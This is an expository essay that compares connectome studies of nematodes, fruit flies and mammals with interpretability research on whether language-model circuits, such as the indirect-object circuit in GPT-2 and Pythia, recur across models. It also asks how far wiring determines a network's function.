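Common descent also means that related species aren't independent data points. Suppose ten species of predatory worm all have a connection that ten bacteria-eating species lack. If the species were independent, a split this exact would occur by chance about once in 185,000 times. But if all ten predators descend from one predatory ancestor, the connection and the habit may each have arisen only once, and any other trait that ancestor passed on to all ten would fit the pattern equally well. The evidence for a link would be much stronger if predation had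 arisen five separate times, and the connection with it each time.

### Two worms separated by 100 million years

The roundworm *Pristionchus pacificus* lives with beetles and preys on other worms, while *C. elegans* lives in rotting fruit and eats bacteria. Their lineages split at least 100 million years ago, before humans and mice diverged. Only about 30% of *P. pacificus* genes have a one-to-one counterpart in *C. elegans*.

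Their nervous systems have nearly the same parts. Hong, Riebesell and colleagues found in *Evolution of neuronal anatomy and circuitry in two highly divergent nematode species* (2019) that each of the worms' main chemical sense organs has 12 neurons in both species. They matched neurons between the species by combining several features, including cell position, axon route and dye uptake, because no single feature identified all the counterparts. The sensory endings had changed more than the cells. Three of the *C. elegans* neurons have wing-shaped endings, but none of the neurons in the predator's organ do.

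A few of these matches were weak. Hong and colleagues listed no positive evidence for the counterpart of the neuron AWA, and they identified ASI's counterpart only by its connections. Any similarity in wiring between ASI and its counterpart is therefore partly a result of how they were matched.

*Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species* (Cook, Kalinski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) extended the comparison to the whole brain. Cook and colleagues traced every neuron in the heads of two adult predators, using images from a 2013 study by Bumbarger and colleagues that had already described wiring differences in the pharynx, the worm's foregut. They matched neurons by cell body position and fibre route, so matched neurons could have different connections. Every neuron type in the *C. elegans* head had a counterpart except AVH, a pair of cells.

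In *C. elegans*, a cell divides to produce AVH and a sister cell that dies, but in *P. pacificus* the mother cell dies before it can divide, so AVH never forms. Cook and colleagues followed the same divisions in two more distant roundworms and saw the *C. elegans* pattern in both, so the change probably happened in the *P. pacificus* lineage. The genus *Pristionchus* has also lost a gene that AVH needs to develop properly.

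The other differences range from the position of cells to individual synapses.

| What changed | In *P. pacificus*, compared with *C. elegans* | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cell position | Four IL2 sensory neurons sit much further forward | Shorter dendrites |
| Projection | URB has no sensory dendrite, and its axon reaches the head muscles | A sensory neuron has become a motor neuron, or the reverse |
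| Projection | FLP, which senses harsh touch, connects to a cell for forward movement instead of one for backward movement | Touch may attract the worm instead of repelling it |
| Projection | RIP, the only link between the brain and the pharynx, also sends signals back into the brain | Signals flow both ways |
| Synapses | ASH, which senses harmful stimuli, has no direct connections to the cells for backward movement | None visible, since ASH still makes the worm reverse |

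Cook and colleagues had no wiring map of an outgroup, so they can't tell in which of the two species URB and the other rewired neurons changed.

### How much of the worms' wiring differs

To measure the differences in wiring, Cook and colleagues added ten *C. elegans* maps, from hatchling to adult. They classed a connection as core if it appeared in all twelve animals, and as species-specific if it appeared in every animal of one species and none of the other.

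This definition filters out most individual variation. If both species make a connection equally often and the animals vary independently, the connection will be misclassified as species-specific in at most about 1 in 220 cases.

About 88% of neuron classes have at least one core connection, and 96% of neurons have at least one species-specific connection. Most neurons therefore differ between the species, but only in a small share of their connections, on average 11% for *C. elegans* neurons and 5% for *P. pacificus* neurons. These two figures probably differ because different numbers of animals were studied for each species.

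Contacts between neurons were conserved across all the animals more often than synapses were. Only 28 species-specific connections joined neurons that touch in one species but not the other. More often, the two neurons touch in both species but have more contact in the one where they connect. Cook and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict synapses from the amount of contact in *C. elegans*, and it also worked well on *P. pacificus*.

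The differences between the two worms are spread over sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons, with no obvious concentration that would trace predation to a few synapses. Cook and colleagues suggest that the changes in RIP and FLP may be connected with hunting, but they call the link to RIP speculation. With only one predator and one bacteria-eater to compare, every difference between the worms correlates equally well with predation. Recordings from these neurons during an attack, or maps of species that became predators independently, would help narrow down which differences matter for predation.

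### Two flies with different tastes

Closely related species should have fewer irrelevant differences. In *Cross-species comparative connectomics reveals the evolution of an olfactory circuit*, Roberts, Giez and colleagues mapped the antennal lobe, the first processing centre for smell, in larvae of two fruit flies. *Drosophila melanogaster* breeds on many fruits, while *D. erecta* breeds only on pandan fruit. The larva has just 21 olfactory sensory neurons, so the researchers could compare the whole circuit synapse by synapse.

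The two species had the same types of neuron in the same numbers, and very similar connections among interneurons. Roberts and colleagues regard these as a basic plan for processing smells. The pathways that carry odour signals onward had changed more, with a systematic shift in the balance between excitation and inhibition. In some neurons, one set of synapses was almost unchanged while another set differed between the species.

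The connectome comparison of fly olfactory circuits used one animal from each species. In The Transmitter's *Cross-species connectome comparison shows uneven olfactory circuit evolution in flies*, the neurobiologist Alexander Bates objected that the differences could be between individuals rather than species. He would have started by measuring how much flies of the same species vary.

Roberts and colleagues tried to control for this by comparing the left and right sides of each brain. A wiring error on one side is unlikely to recur on the other, so a difference between the species that appears on both sides is probably not due to such an error. But the two sides share the animal's age, diet and genes. As the Kenyon cell counts showed, the two sides of one brain can match closely even when two flies differ a lot. A shift in excitation across the whole circuit could similarly come from something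 that affected the whole larva. Ruling out individual differences would require comparing more larvae.

Adding a third species to a comparison can help show which lineage changed. In *Evolution of connectivity architecture in the Drosophila mushroom body*, Ellis, Bervoets and colleagues (2024) compared *D. melanogaster*, *D. simulans* and *D. sechellia*, which specializes on one toxic fruit. *D. simulans* and *D. sechellia* are more closely related to each other than to *D. melanogaster*, so *D. melanogaster* serves as the outgroup. If *D. melanogaster* and *D. simulans* share a wiring pattern that *D. sechellia* lacks, the change probably occurred in *D. sechellia*.

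### A family tree from brain scans

Comparisons of mammals cover many more species in less detail. In *A connectomics-based taxonomy of mammals*, Suarez, Yovel and colleagues used MRI scans of preserved brains from 124 species. They divided each brain into 200 regions and estimated which regions were connected by nerve fibres. Region 17 in a bat has no particular relation to region 17 in a horse, so they needed a way to compare brains without pairing their regions.

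They used the eigenvalues of a matrix built from each network. These are a list of numbers that depends on the pattern of connections but not on how anyone numbers the regions. The distance between species A and B is

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \cos(\lambda_A, \lambda_B),$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the two lists. Species in the same order, such as two primates or two rodents, had an average distance of 0.43, compared with 0.55 for species in different orders. If we pick one pair of each kind at random, the pair from the same order is closer about 68% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so ancestry shows up in the wiring, but only moderately.

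Suarez and colleagues reported a p-value below $10^{-4}$, which probably overstates the certainty. Their analysis covered 6,105 pairs formed from 111 species. Each species belongs to 110 pairs, so the pairs, like the ten predatory worms, are not independent. Small and large brains were also scanned in different scanners. Species in the same order tend to have brains of similar size, so some of their similarity may come from the equipment.

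The worm maps also suggest caution about such summaries. When Cook and colleagues grouped their maps using general network statistics, the maps clustered mainly by developmental stage, and the adult predators resembled half-grown *C. elegans* in several ways.

### The universality hypothesis

In interpretability research, the universality hypothesis holds that different models, trained independently, learn the same features and circuits. Olah and colleagues proposed it in *Zoom In* based on a handful of simple features, such as curve detectors, that recurred in several image models.

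If the hypothesis is true, researchers could study a circuit once and expect to find it elsewhere. The evidence so far is mixed. Only a few per cent of GPT-2's neurons recur across models trained from different random seeds, while induction heads appear in many kinds of language models. To test whether larger circuits recur, researchers have repeatedly used the Mary-and-John task, formally called indirect object identification.

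In 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to predict "Mary" as the recipient when John gives the drink. The circuit has three main steps.

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Inhibition heads use this to write a signal that steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

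Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for this circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has about three times as many parameters. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. Every type of head in the smaller model's circuit was also active in the larger one.

One type of head, the negative mover, behaved differently in the two models. In GPT-2 Small, negative movers attend to all the names and lower their scores, including that of the correct name. In GPT-2 Medium, the one active negative mover attends only to the second "John" and lowers that name's score. It was the most important single head for the answer.

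### The same task in Pythia

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the task in Pythia models, which come from a different developer. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, never learned it. Those with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters all used inhibition heads and name movers. They also had heads like GPT-2's negative movers, which are more generally called copy-suppression heads.

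| Part of the circuit | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | Pythia-160M | Larger Pythia models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover heads | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inhibition heads | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Duplicate-token heads | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Heads that suppress names | work against the right answer | help | help | help |

The details don't divide by model family. GPT-2 Medium's suppressing head works more like Pythia's than like those in GPT-2 Small. Size doesn't explain this either, because Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 Small.

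Both studies paired heads by function, which already assumes some similarity. But once the researchers had labelled the heads, they could test which types influence which. Path patching showed that name movers in both families depend on a signal from inhibition heads to pick the right name, which the labels did not guarantee. The models therefore share some wiring between roles, even though individual heads have no counterparts.

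A search that starts from GPT-2's circuit is also more likely to find that same circuit. Tigges and colleagues checked how much of the behaviour the known steps explain. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating all the heads that could have acted there. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. These shares are high, but some of the behaviour could still come from routes that nobody has described.

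### Heads change while the algorithm stays

Pythia's developers saved 154 checkpoints of each model during training, so Tigges and colleagues could also follow the circuit over time. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model continued to solve the task. Once the circuit had formed, the shares for the three steps stayed roughly constant across the tested checkpoints.

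Researchers comparing two of these checkpoints head by head would find partly different circuits, even though the roles within them are the same. Both checkpoints come from one training run, so it is clear which heads correspond. Tigges and colleagues warn that the results may differ for harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms.

Even the Mary-and-John task may not have a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports tests on variants of several tasks, including a version of this one with three people. Circuits extracted from one variant often failed to reproduce the same model's behaviour on another. Pairs in which each circuit failed on the other's variant had a median edge overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for pairs in which both circuits worked, so overlap was a poor guide to whether a circuit would transfer. A match between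 two models' circuits on one sentence pattern is therefore evidence only about that pattern.

### Shared circuits across tasks

Merullo and colleagues also compared the name task with a question about coloured objects. The model reads that a table holds a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then has to give the colour of the pencil. In GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for the two tasks contained 32 distinct heads between them and shared 25, or 78%. This figure compares two tasks in one model, so it does not measure how similar two models are.

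Li and Subramani object that studies of shared circuits treat shared parts as a sign of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs those parts. In their own tests, the coarse circuits for unrelated tasks overlapped too.

Merullo and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. They report that GPT-2 Small's circuit for completing a range of years, which other researchers found, shares essentially no heads with its circuit for the name task. They also adjusted four heads that contribute to the name task but help little with the colour question, making them act as they do in the name task. Accuracy on the colour question rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This result is better evidence of a common mechanism than the 78% overlap. It also suggests that GPT-2 and Pythia may share a general method for choosing among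 words in the text, rather than a circuit specific to indirect objects.

### When the ancestor is still available

Biologists usually have to infer what an ancestor was like, but researchers studying a retrained AI model can often run the original. Kong and colleagues could therefore be sure which model had changed in each of the two pairs they studied, where the original had been retrained to fill in masked words. Dream comes from a Qwen model and DiffuLLaMA from a Llama model, each with about 7 billion parameters.

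Besides edge overlap, they measured the average depth of the circuit, weighting each layer by its importance to the task. They used only prompts that both models in a pair answered correctly.

| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Overlap, Llama and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
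| Arithmetic expression | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The last two tasks depend on constraints across the whole sequence, and their computation moved about ten layers earlier in both pairs. Overlap was much less consistent. In Dream, the missing-phrase task kept more of its edges than the indirect-object task did, but in DiffuLLaMA it kept fewer.

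The Qwen and Llama models started from separate weights, so the move to earlier layers is, in biological terms, a derived change that arose independently in two lineages. Retraining simultaneously changed the objective, the data and how the models receive input, so Kong and colleagues don't attribute the shift to any one of them.

### Several questions in one

There may be no single answer to whether circuits are universal. Wilam used two coding models, one from Qwen and one from DeepSeek, to separate three questions: which concepts have their own neurons, which layers those neurons are in, and how the set of neurons grows from layer to layer.

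For each of 58 constructs in the programming language Python, such as a loop, Wilam recorded the neurons that were active in every prompt containing the construct. Call this set $A$. Other prompts contained the same keyword as ordinary text, for example in a comment, and gave a set $B$. The share of neurons specific to the concept is

$$\frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|},$$

the part of $A$ that is not in $B$. The two models ranked the constructs similarly on this measure, with a correlation of 0.64. For 57 constructs in another language, Rust, it was 0.67.

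The models were much less similar in layer position, with the same concepts appearing in layers far apart, and in growth. In Qwen, some Python concepts had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3 that DeepSeek lacked. Wilam concludes that content is universal but its organisation is not.

Two models and a correlation of about 0.65 are weak evidence for that conclusion. Wilam also found that a concept's score depends heavily on how ambiguous its keyword is. For example, the word "for" is common in English, whereas some keywords hardly occur outside code. The models may agree on the ranking mainly because both learned from text in which the same keywords are ambiguous.

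### What plays the part of ancestry

Two models can resemble each other because of anything their training had in common.

| What the models share | What it can pass on | A comparison that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The parts themselves, in the same positions | Models trained from separate random starts |
| Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs | Behaviour, and perhaps the method behind it | Models trained only on text written by people |
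| Training text | Which patterns occur, and how often | Models trained on unrelated text, such as different languages |
| Tokenizer | The units a circuit handles, such as whether a name is one token or two | Models that divide text differently |
| Architecture | Which operations are easy, such as copying a word through attention | A network without attention |

Of these, only shared base weights count as descent. When two training runs of one model differ only in their random seed and develop the same circuit, they have converged, but under almost identical conditions. Their agreement shows that this training recipe reliably produces the circuit, but not whether a different recipe would.

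The Pythia models share their training text, tokenizer and basic architecture, so finding the same circuit in several sizes is closer to one observation than to several, as with the ten predatory worms. Agreement between Pythia and GPT-2 is stronger evidence, although both are transformers and Pythia's training text includes a collection of web pages modelled on the one OpenAI assembled for GPT-2. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* reports its highest score for circuit transfer between two sizes of Llama, as one would expect from models built in a similar way, though its circuits leave out attention heads.

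A better test of convergence would change these factors one at a time. For the indirect-object task, a lab could train small models on two languages, with two tokenizers and two architectures, one without attention. Training three seeds of each combination would produce 24 models but only eight independent conditions. The researchers would also need to work out each model's method without using GPT-2's circuit as a template.

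A network without attention has no attention heads to match, so the researchers would have to compare steps in the computation instead. They could erase the information that "John" appeared twice and see whether the model still chose "Mary". If the models from every recipe depended on this information, the task would be the most likely reason. If only the models with attention did, the circuit in GPT-2 and Pythia would look more like a consequence of their architecture.

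## Whether wiring determines function

If wiring doesn't determine function, two networks can compute differently even when their parts match and they share more of their wiring than chance or common descent would explain. In animals, many things that affect computation can vary while the connections stay the same.

### What a connectome leaves out

Researchers first ran into this problem with *C. elegans*, where early guesses from the wiring diagram about how signals flow were mostly wrong. Using the diagram as a guide, they killed neurons with a laser to find out which ones a worm needs to move away from a light touch. The PLM neurons, which sense touch on the tail, make 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron. Only one of those classes, PVC, was essential, and PLM connects to it through two chemical synapses and two gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. For touch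 on the head, the essential link is two synapses out of 58.

A map of synapses also doesn't reliably show whether a connection excites or inhibits. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the worm neuron AFD, which can inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate but excites it overall because it also releases peptides.

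Gap junctions are hard to see in electron micrographs, and their effects can oppose those of chemical synapses. The chemical synapses of the worm's ADL neurons drive it away from a pheromone, but the same neurons' gap junctions promote gathering with other worms. The wiring alone doesn't show which effect will be stronger.

The stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 27 neurons that controls a crab's stomach muscles, can change its activity greatly while its wiring stays the same. It produces two rhythms, and many of its neurons switch between them. Neuromodulators, chemicals that diffuse to many cells and alter them for seconds to hours, act on every neuron and synapse in the ganglion. They can strengthen a synapse that previously had no effect, silence a whole circuit, or make a neuron that fires steadily fire in bursts instead.

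The electrical properties of individual neurons matter too. Researchers used a computer to imitate inhibitory synapses between two of the crab's neurons that don't normally connect, and the neurons began to fire in turn. Changing one of the currents through a neuron's membrane greatly changed the length of the cycle, even when the artificial synapses stayed the same.

Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, list other things that wiring diagrams leave out, including learning, metabolism and the activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Such a list shows that factors other than wiring matter, but not how much of a nervous system's activity wiring fails to predict.

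### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

Randi and colleagues measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons responded to a pulse of light and carried an indicator that glowed more brightly when the neuron was active. Every 30 seconds, they stimulated one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and recorded the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66% of all possible pairs in the head.

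They used one statistical test to find pairs in which the second neuron reliably responded, and another to find pairs in which it reliably didn't. Many pairs passed neither test. The first test found 1,310 functional connections, about 6% of the pairs. These connections can run through other neurons, and the shortest wired route between two functionally connected neurons had 2.1 steps on average.

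Directly connected pairs of neurons were more likely to show a response than pairs connected only indirectly. Yet a large fraction of the directly connected pairs met the test's criterion for no response.

A synapse count describes only the direct connection between two neurons, whereas a response can arrive by any route. To make a fair comparison, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, taking connection strengths from synapse counts and signs from gene expression. They stimulated each simulated neuron and looked for the best line $y = mx$ between the predicted responses $x$ and the measured ones $y$. The fit is

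$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - m x_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average response $\bar{y}$ for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0.

The wiring was still informative, because pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. When Randi and colleagues used a computer to find the best sign and strength for every existing connection, the fit improved but remained poor.

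### Signals outside the synapses

A neuron can signal cells it has no synapse with by releasing peptides and other transmitters that diffuse through the surrounding fluid. To find out how much this matters, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts this kind of release. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections, and their responses agreed somewhat better with the wiring diagram.

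The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would produce no response in three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly. The responses were weak or absent in the mutants, and all three types have receptors for RID's peptides.

Randi and colleagues then searched for pairs of neurons that had a functional connection in normal worms but reliably showed no response in the mutants. They found 53 pairs that may communicate entirely outside synapses. Signals in these pairs were about as fast as those in other functional connections, so diffusing peptides can do more than slowly change a circuit's state.

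The experiment has limits. The worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain crawled at only 0.02 millimetres per second when free, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. Some of the poor fit may also come from wrong assumptions in the simulation. But the evidence from RID doesn't depend much on the simulation, since it has no direct connection to any of the three types.

### A better model of the same worm

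Later work suggests that much of the disagreement came from not knowing how strong the connections are. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model fitted to recordings of worms under this kind of stimulation. In outline, it is

$$x_{t+1} = Wx_t + \text{stimulus} + \text{noise},$$

where $x_t$ is the activity of all the neurons at time $t$. An entry in $W$ can differ from zero only if the connectome contains a synapse between those two neurons.

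The model's predictions for animals outside its training data were 92% as good as the reproducibility of the responses allowed. It also predicted responses between neurons with no direct connection, because a signal can pass through other neurons on the way. The influence of neuron $j$ on neuron $i$ after two steps is $\sum_k W_{ik}W_{kj}$, which can be large even if $W_{ij}$ is zero.

The accuracy of the predictions depended on where the connections were, not just on the number of adjustable parameters. Models with the same number of connections in shuffled positions did much worse, and adding connections that the connectome lacks didn't improve the predictions.

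That last result and the evidence from the mutants can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The 53 candidate pairs are only about 4% of the functional connections, and strengths fitted to the wired routes can account for some of the effect of diffusing peptides. The model can predict most responses without representing peptide signalling separately, even though the mutants are direct evidence that this signalling exists.

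The connectome determined which connection strengths in $W$ could be non-zero, and recordings determined their values, so two worms with the same synapses could still have different strengths. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes a similar approach for the fly. Researchers would stimulate neurons at random to estimate how strongly they affect each other, and use the connectome to narrow down the possibilities so they need less data.

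### Training a simulated fly to see motion

In the fly's visual system, researchers have predicted activity without fitting a model to any recordings. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, simulated 64 cell types that process motion. The voltage $V_i$ of each neuron follows an equation of roughly this form:

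$$\tau_i \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j \sigma_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,N_{ij}\max(0, V_j) + \text{light}_i.$$

The connectome gives $N_{ij}$, the number of synapses that neuron $i$ receives from neuron $j$. Data on transmitters and receptors give the sign $\sigma_{ij}$. The unknowns are the strength of a single synapse, $\alpha_{ij}$, and each neuron's response time $\tau_i$ and resting voltage $V_i^{\text{rest}}$. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that neurons of one type have the same properties. This left 734 unknowns for a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

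The researchers chose these numbers by training the network to estimate motion in video clips. They trained it 50 times, got 50 different solutions, and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark, and the median prediction was right for all 32. The models also correctly identified the T4 and T5 cells as motion detectors and predicted that the neurons that send them input do not detect motion.

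Removing parts of the method showed what each contributed.

| What the model had | Preference for light or dark | Direction of motion |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed wiring and training | accurate | accurate |
| Detailed wiring, random values for the unknowns | accurate | poor |
| Training, but wiring known only between cell types | poor | poor |

The preference for light or dark seems to follow mainly from the wiring and from whether each connection excites or inhibits. Detecting the direction of motion requires comparing what the eye sees now with what it saw a moment ago, so it depends on timing, which a connectome doesn't record. Lappalainen and colleagues could fill in the missing information through training, but only because they already knew what the circuit was for, which researchers trying to infer function from wiring usually don't know.

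### When wiring is nearly enough

In 2024, Shiu and colleagues modeled the whole FlyWire brain without training the model on a task. They gave every neuron the same simple electrical properties, set connection strengths from synapse counts, and used predicted transmitters to determine whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It did this without gap junctions, neuromodulators or any representation of hunger.

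Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied when wiring can be used to predict a network's activity. They trained a "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network that had the same connections but different neuron properties, which were hidden from the student. The shared wiring often wasn't enough to make their activity match, but adding recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could be.

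Feedback makes it hard to predict a neuron's activity from wiring alone. Suppose a neuron excites itself, so that its activity at each step is $g$ times its activity at the step before, and the connectome shows the loop but not the gain $g$. A signal that starts at 1 shrinks to 0.12 after 20 steps if $g$ is 0.9, but grows to 6.7 if $g$ is 1.1. Recording the neuron for a few steps would reveal the gain. Without a loop, the same uncertainty would change the neuron's response by only about 20%. A feeding reflex may be easier to predict than a memory because it depends less on loops that hold activity over time.

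People can sometimes infer function from wiring without simulating anything. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) analysed the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system and predicted that these cells respond to the orientation of edges and help the fly recognise shapes. According to Kyllmann and Keesey, later recordings confirmed the prediction for three of the six types, the Dm3 cells.

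Kyllmann and Keesey describe another case involving two types of visual neuron, LC10a and LC10c. Each excites an inhibitory cell that suppresses the other, an arrangement that looks like a toggle switch. Neurons involved in aggression connect to the same circuit, and later experiments showed that aggressive behaviour does depend on the switch. But researchers already knew that LC10 neurons respond to objects the size of a fly, which they could not have learned from the wiring alone.

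### Asking a language model what a neuron does

Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, automated this kind of reasoning. Their software searched the scientific literature for experiments on fly neurons and found usable descriptions for 411 of about 9,000 cell types. They added lists that experts had compiled by hand. For each cell type in the brain, the software then gave a language model the type's inputs and outputs, with their signs and strengths, and the known functions of connected neurons. It left out anything known about the type itself and prompted the model to suggest a likely function.

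Yin and Cardona scored the answers by converting each description into a vector and comparing the vectors' directions. Among 488 types with known functions, the answers were closer to the published description of the right type than to those of other types. The median difference in cosine similarity was 0.088, statistically clear but small.

They also removed the known functions and disguised the names of all the other neurons, leaving the language model with the wiring and the name of the type in question. Scores fell for 77% of the types. For example, the neuron CB0499 helps a fly extend its proboscis to feed, but the language model suggested from the wiring that it was a "left-preferring decision gate" and didn't mention taste or feeding. When Yin and Cardona restored the known functions and disguised every name, including that of the type in question, scores were nearly as good as with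 the full information. So the language model was not just recalling what it had read about each neuron.

On 20 June 2026, the software proposed that a visual cell called LoVPN responds to objects mainly when other senses are quiet. The next day, another team released a study in which LoVPN became more responsive to light after the fly's antennae were removed. This is encouraging, but it's the only time the software has been tested on an unpublished result. Yin and Cardona also haven't checked systematically whether descriptions with a high similarity score agree about function. Two descriptions can have similar vectors just because they concern the same general subject.

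### A microprocessor with no secrets

Missing data can't be the whole problem. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They had its complete wiring diagram and could simulate and record every transistor while the chip ran three video games, including *Donkey Kong*.

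"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment on a simulated chip that ran three video games, in which the researchers disabled the transistors one at a time. Disabling nearly half of them made no difference, and disabling a similar number stopped all three games. The rest stopped only one or two games when disabled. A neuroscientist might have concluded that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*, but each transistor is a simple switch that takes part in general operations, and one game happened to need some operations that another didn't.

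Jonas and Kording also ran an algorithm, designed for connectomes, that sorts parts into types by their connections. It found several types, although the chip's transistors are physically all of one kind. Some of these types reflected differences in how the chip uses its transistors, but they fell far short of an engineer's description of the chip, in which registers store numbers and other units add them or decode instructions.

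The chip's wiring did determine what it computed, since a simulation built from the wiring diagram ran the games. But the attempt to work out the computation from the wiring failed. Without an explanation of how the chip computes, a researcher can still conclude that two identical chips compute the same thing, but cannot easily tell which differences between two similar chips are important.

One reply is that a chip is a poor model of a brain, because its transistors are interchangeable, whereas a neuron's shape, lineage and transmitter give clues to its role. The successes in the fly support this reply. Kyllmann and Keesey use the microprocessor example to argue nearly the opposite, that nobody could hope to reverse-engineer one without its wiring diagram. The two positions are compatible if a wiring diagram is necessary but not sufficient.

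### The same list for an AI model

A transformer's weights, together with the code that runs them, leave nothing out.

| Missing from a connectome | In a transformer |
|---|---|
| Sign and strength of connections | Every weight gives both exactly |
| Each neuron's dynamics | The code specifies how every neuron responds |
| Gap junctions and diffusing signals | Every influence passes through a known operation |
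| Neuromodulators and the animal's state | The text so far plays this part, and researchers can read it |

A model's full weight graph does determine its function. Given the same input, two models with the same code and weights produce the same next-token scores, apart from small rounding differences.

But researchers who compare models usually compare extracted circuits, and a bare list of edges omits much of what the weights contain. Counting only the edges that two circuits share discards the signs and strengths of those connections, which connectomics has been trying to add to its own wiring diagrams. For example, an edge from a name-suppressing head to the output would count as shared between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, although it works against the right answer in GPT-2 Small and supports it in GPT-2 Medium.

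A second difficulty is that the routes a transformer uses depend on its input. When an attention head moves information from position $j$ to position $i$, it adds

$$\alpha_{ij}(x)\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

to the residual stream. The matrix $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output weights and never changes after training. The attention $\alpha_{ij}(x)$ depends on the text $x$. If it is close to zero, nothing travels along that route, however large the weights are.

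MLP neurons can also open and close routes. Suppose neuron B receives input from A and G, and C receives input from B:

$$B = \max(0,\, A + G - 1), \qquad C = 2B.$$

Raising A from 0 to 0.5 raises C from 0 to 1 if G is 1, but has no effect on C if G is 0, because B stays at zero. G therefore acts on the route from A to C somewhat as a neuromodulator acts on a synapse in the crab. The difference is that a researcher can see G and calculate its effect on any input.

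A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, so a connection may also have no single meaning. If a neuron responds to both legal language and programming errors, removing it would damage the model's handling of both. A researcher who tested only one might wrongly conclude that the neuron specializes in it, just as someone might conclude that a transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong* because removing it stops the game from running.

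### How an attribution graph deals with this

Attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues introduced in 2025, avoid both difficulties by replacing neurons with features and covering one input at a time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a Gemma model that handles images as well as text.

1. Train a transcoder for each MLP. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its own input it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It calculates feature strengths $z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It keeps only the largest 48 and converts them into a predicted output, $\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$.
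2. Put the transcoders in place of the MLPs. The result is called the replacement model.
3. Record what each transcoder gets wrong, $e(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$, and add it to the graph as an error node.
4. Run one prompt and freeze the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the on-off state of each feature at the values they take on that prompt. With these fixed, every remaining step is linear.
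5. Calculate the contribution of each active feature $s$ to each later feature $t$ as
$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$
where $a_s$ is the strength of feature $s$. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ combines all the frozen routes from the direction that $s$ writes to the direction that $t$ reads.
6. Remove the edges that contribute very little.

Before the last step, the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its total input. Suppose a late feature promotes the answer "Austin" for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". With invented numbers, a Texas feature of strength 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, a "capital" feature of strength 3 and weight 0.4 contributes 1.2, and an error node contributes 0.3, so the late feature's total input is 3.5.

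### What freezing hides

An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended where it did. In the Mary-and-John task, the graph would show information flowing from "Mary" to the output, but not how the inhibition heads steered attention away from "John". Two models could have matching graphs for this prompt even if they steered attention differently.

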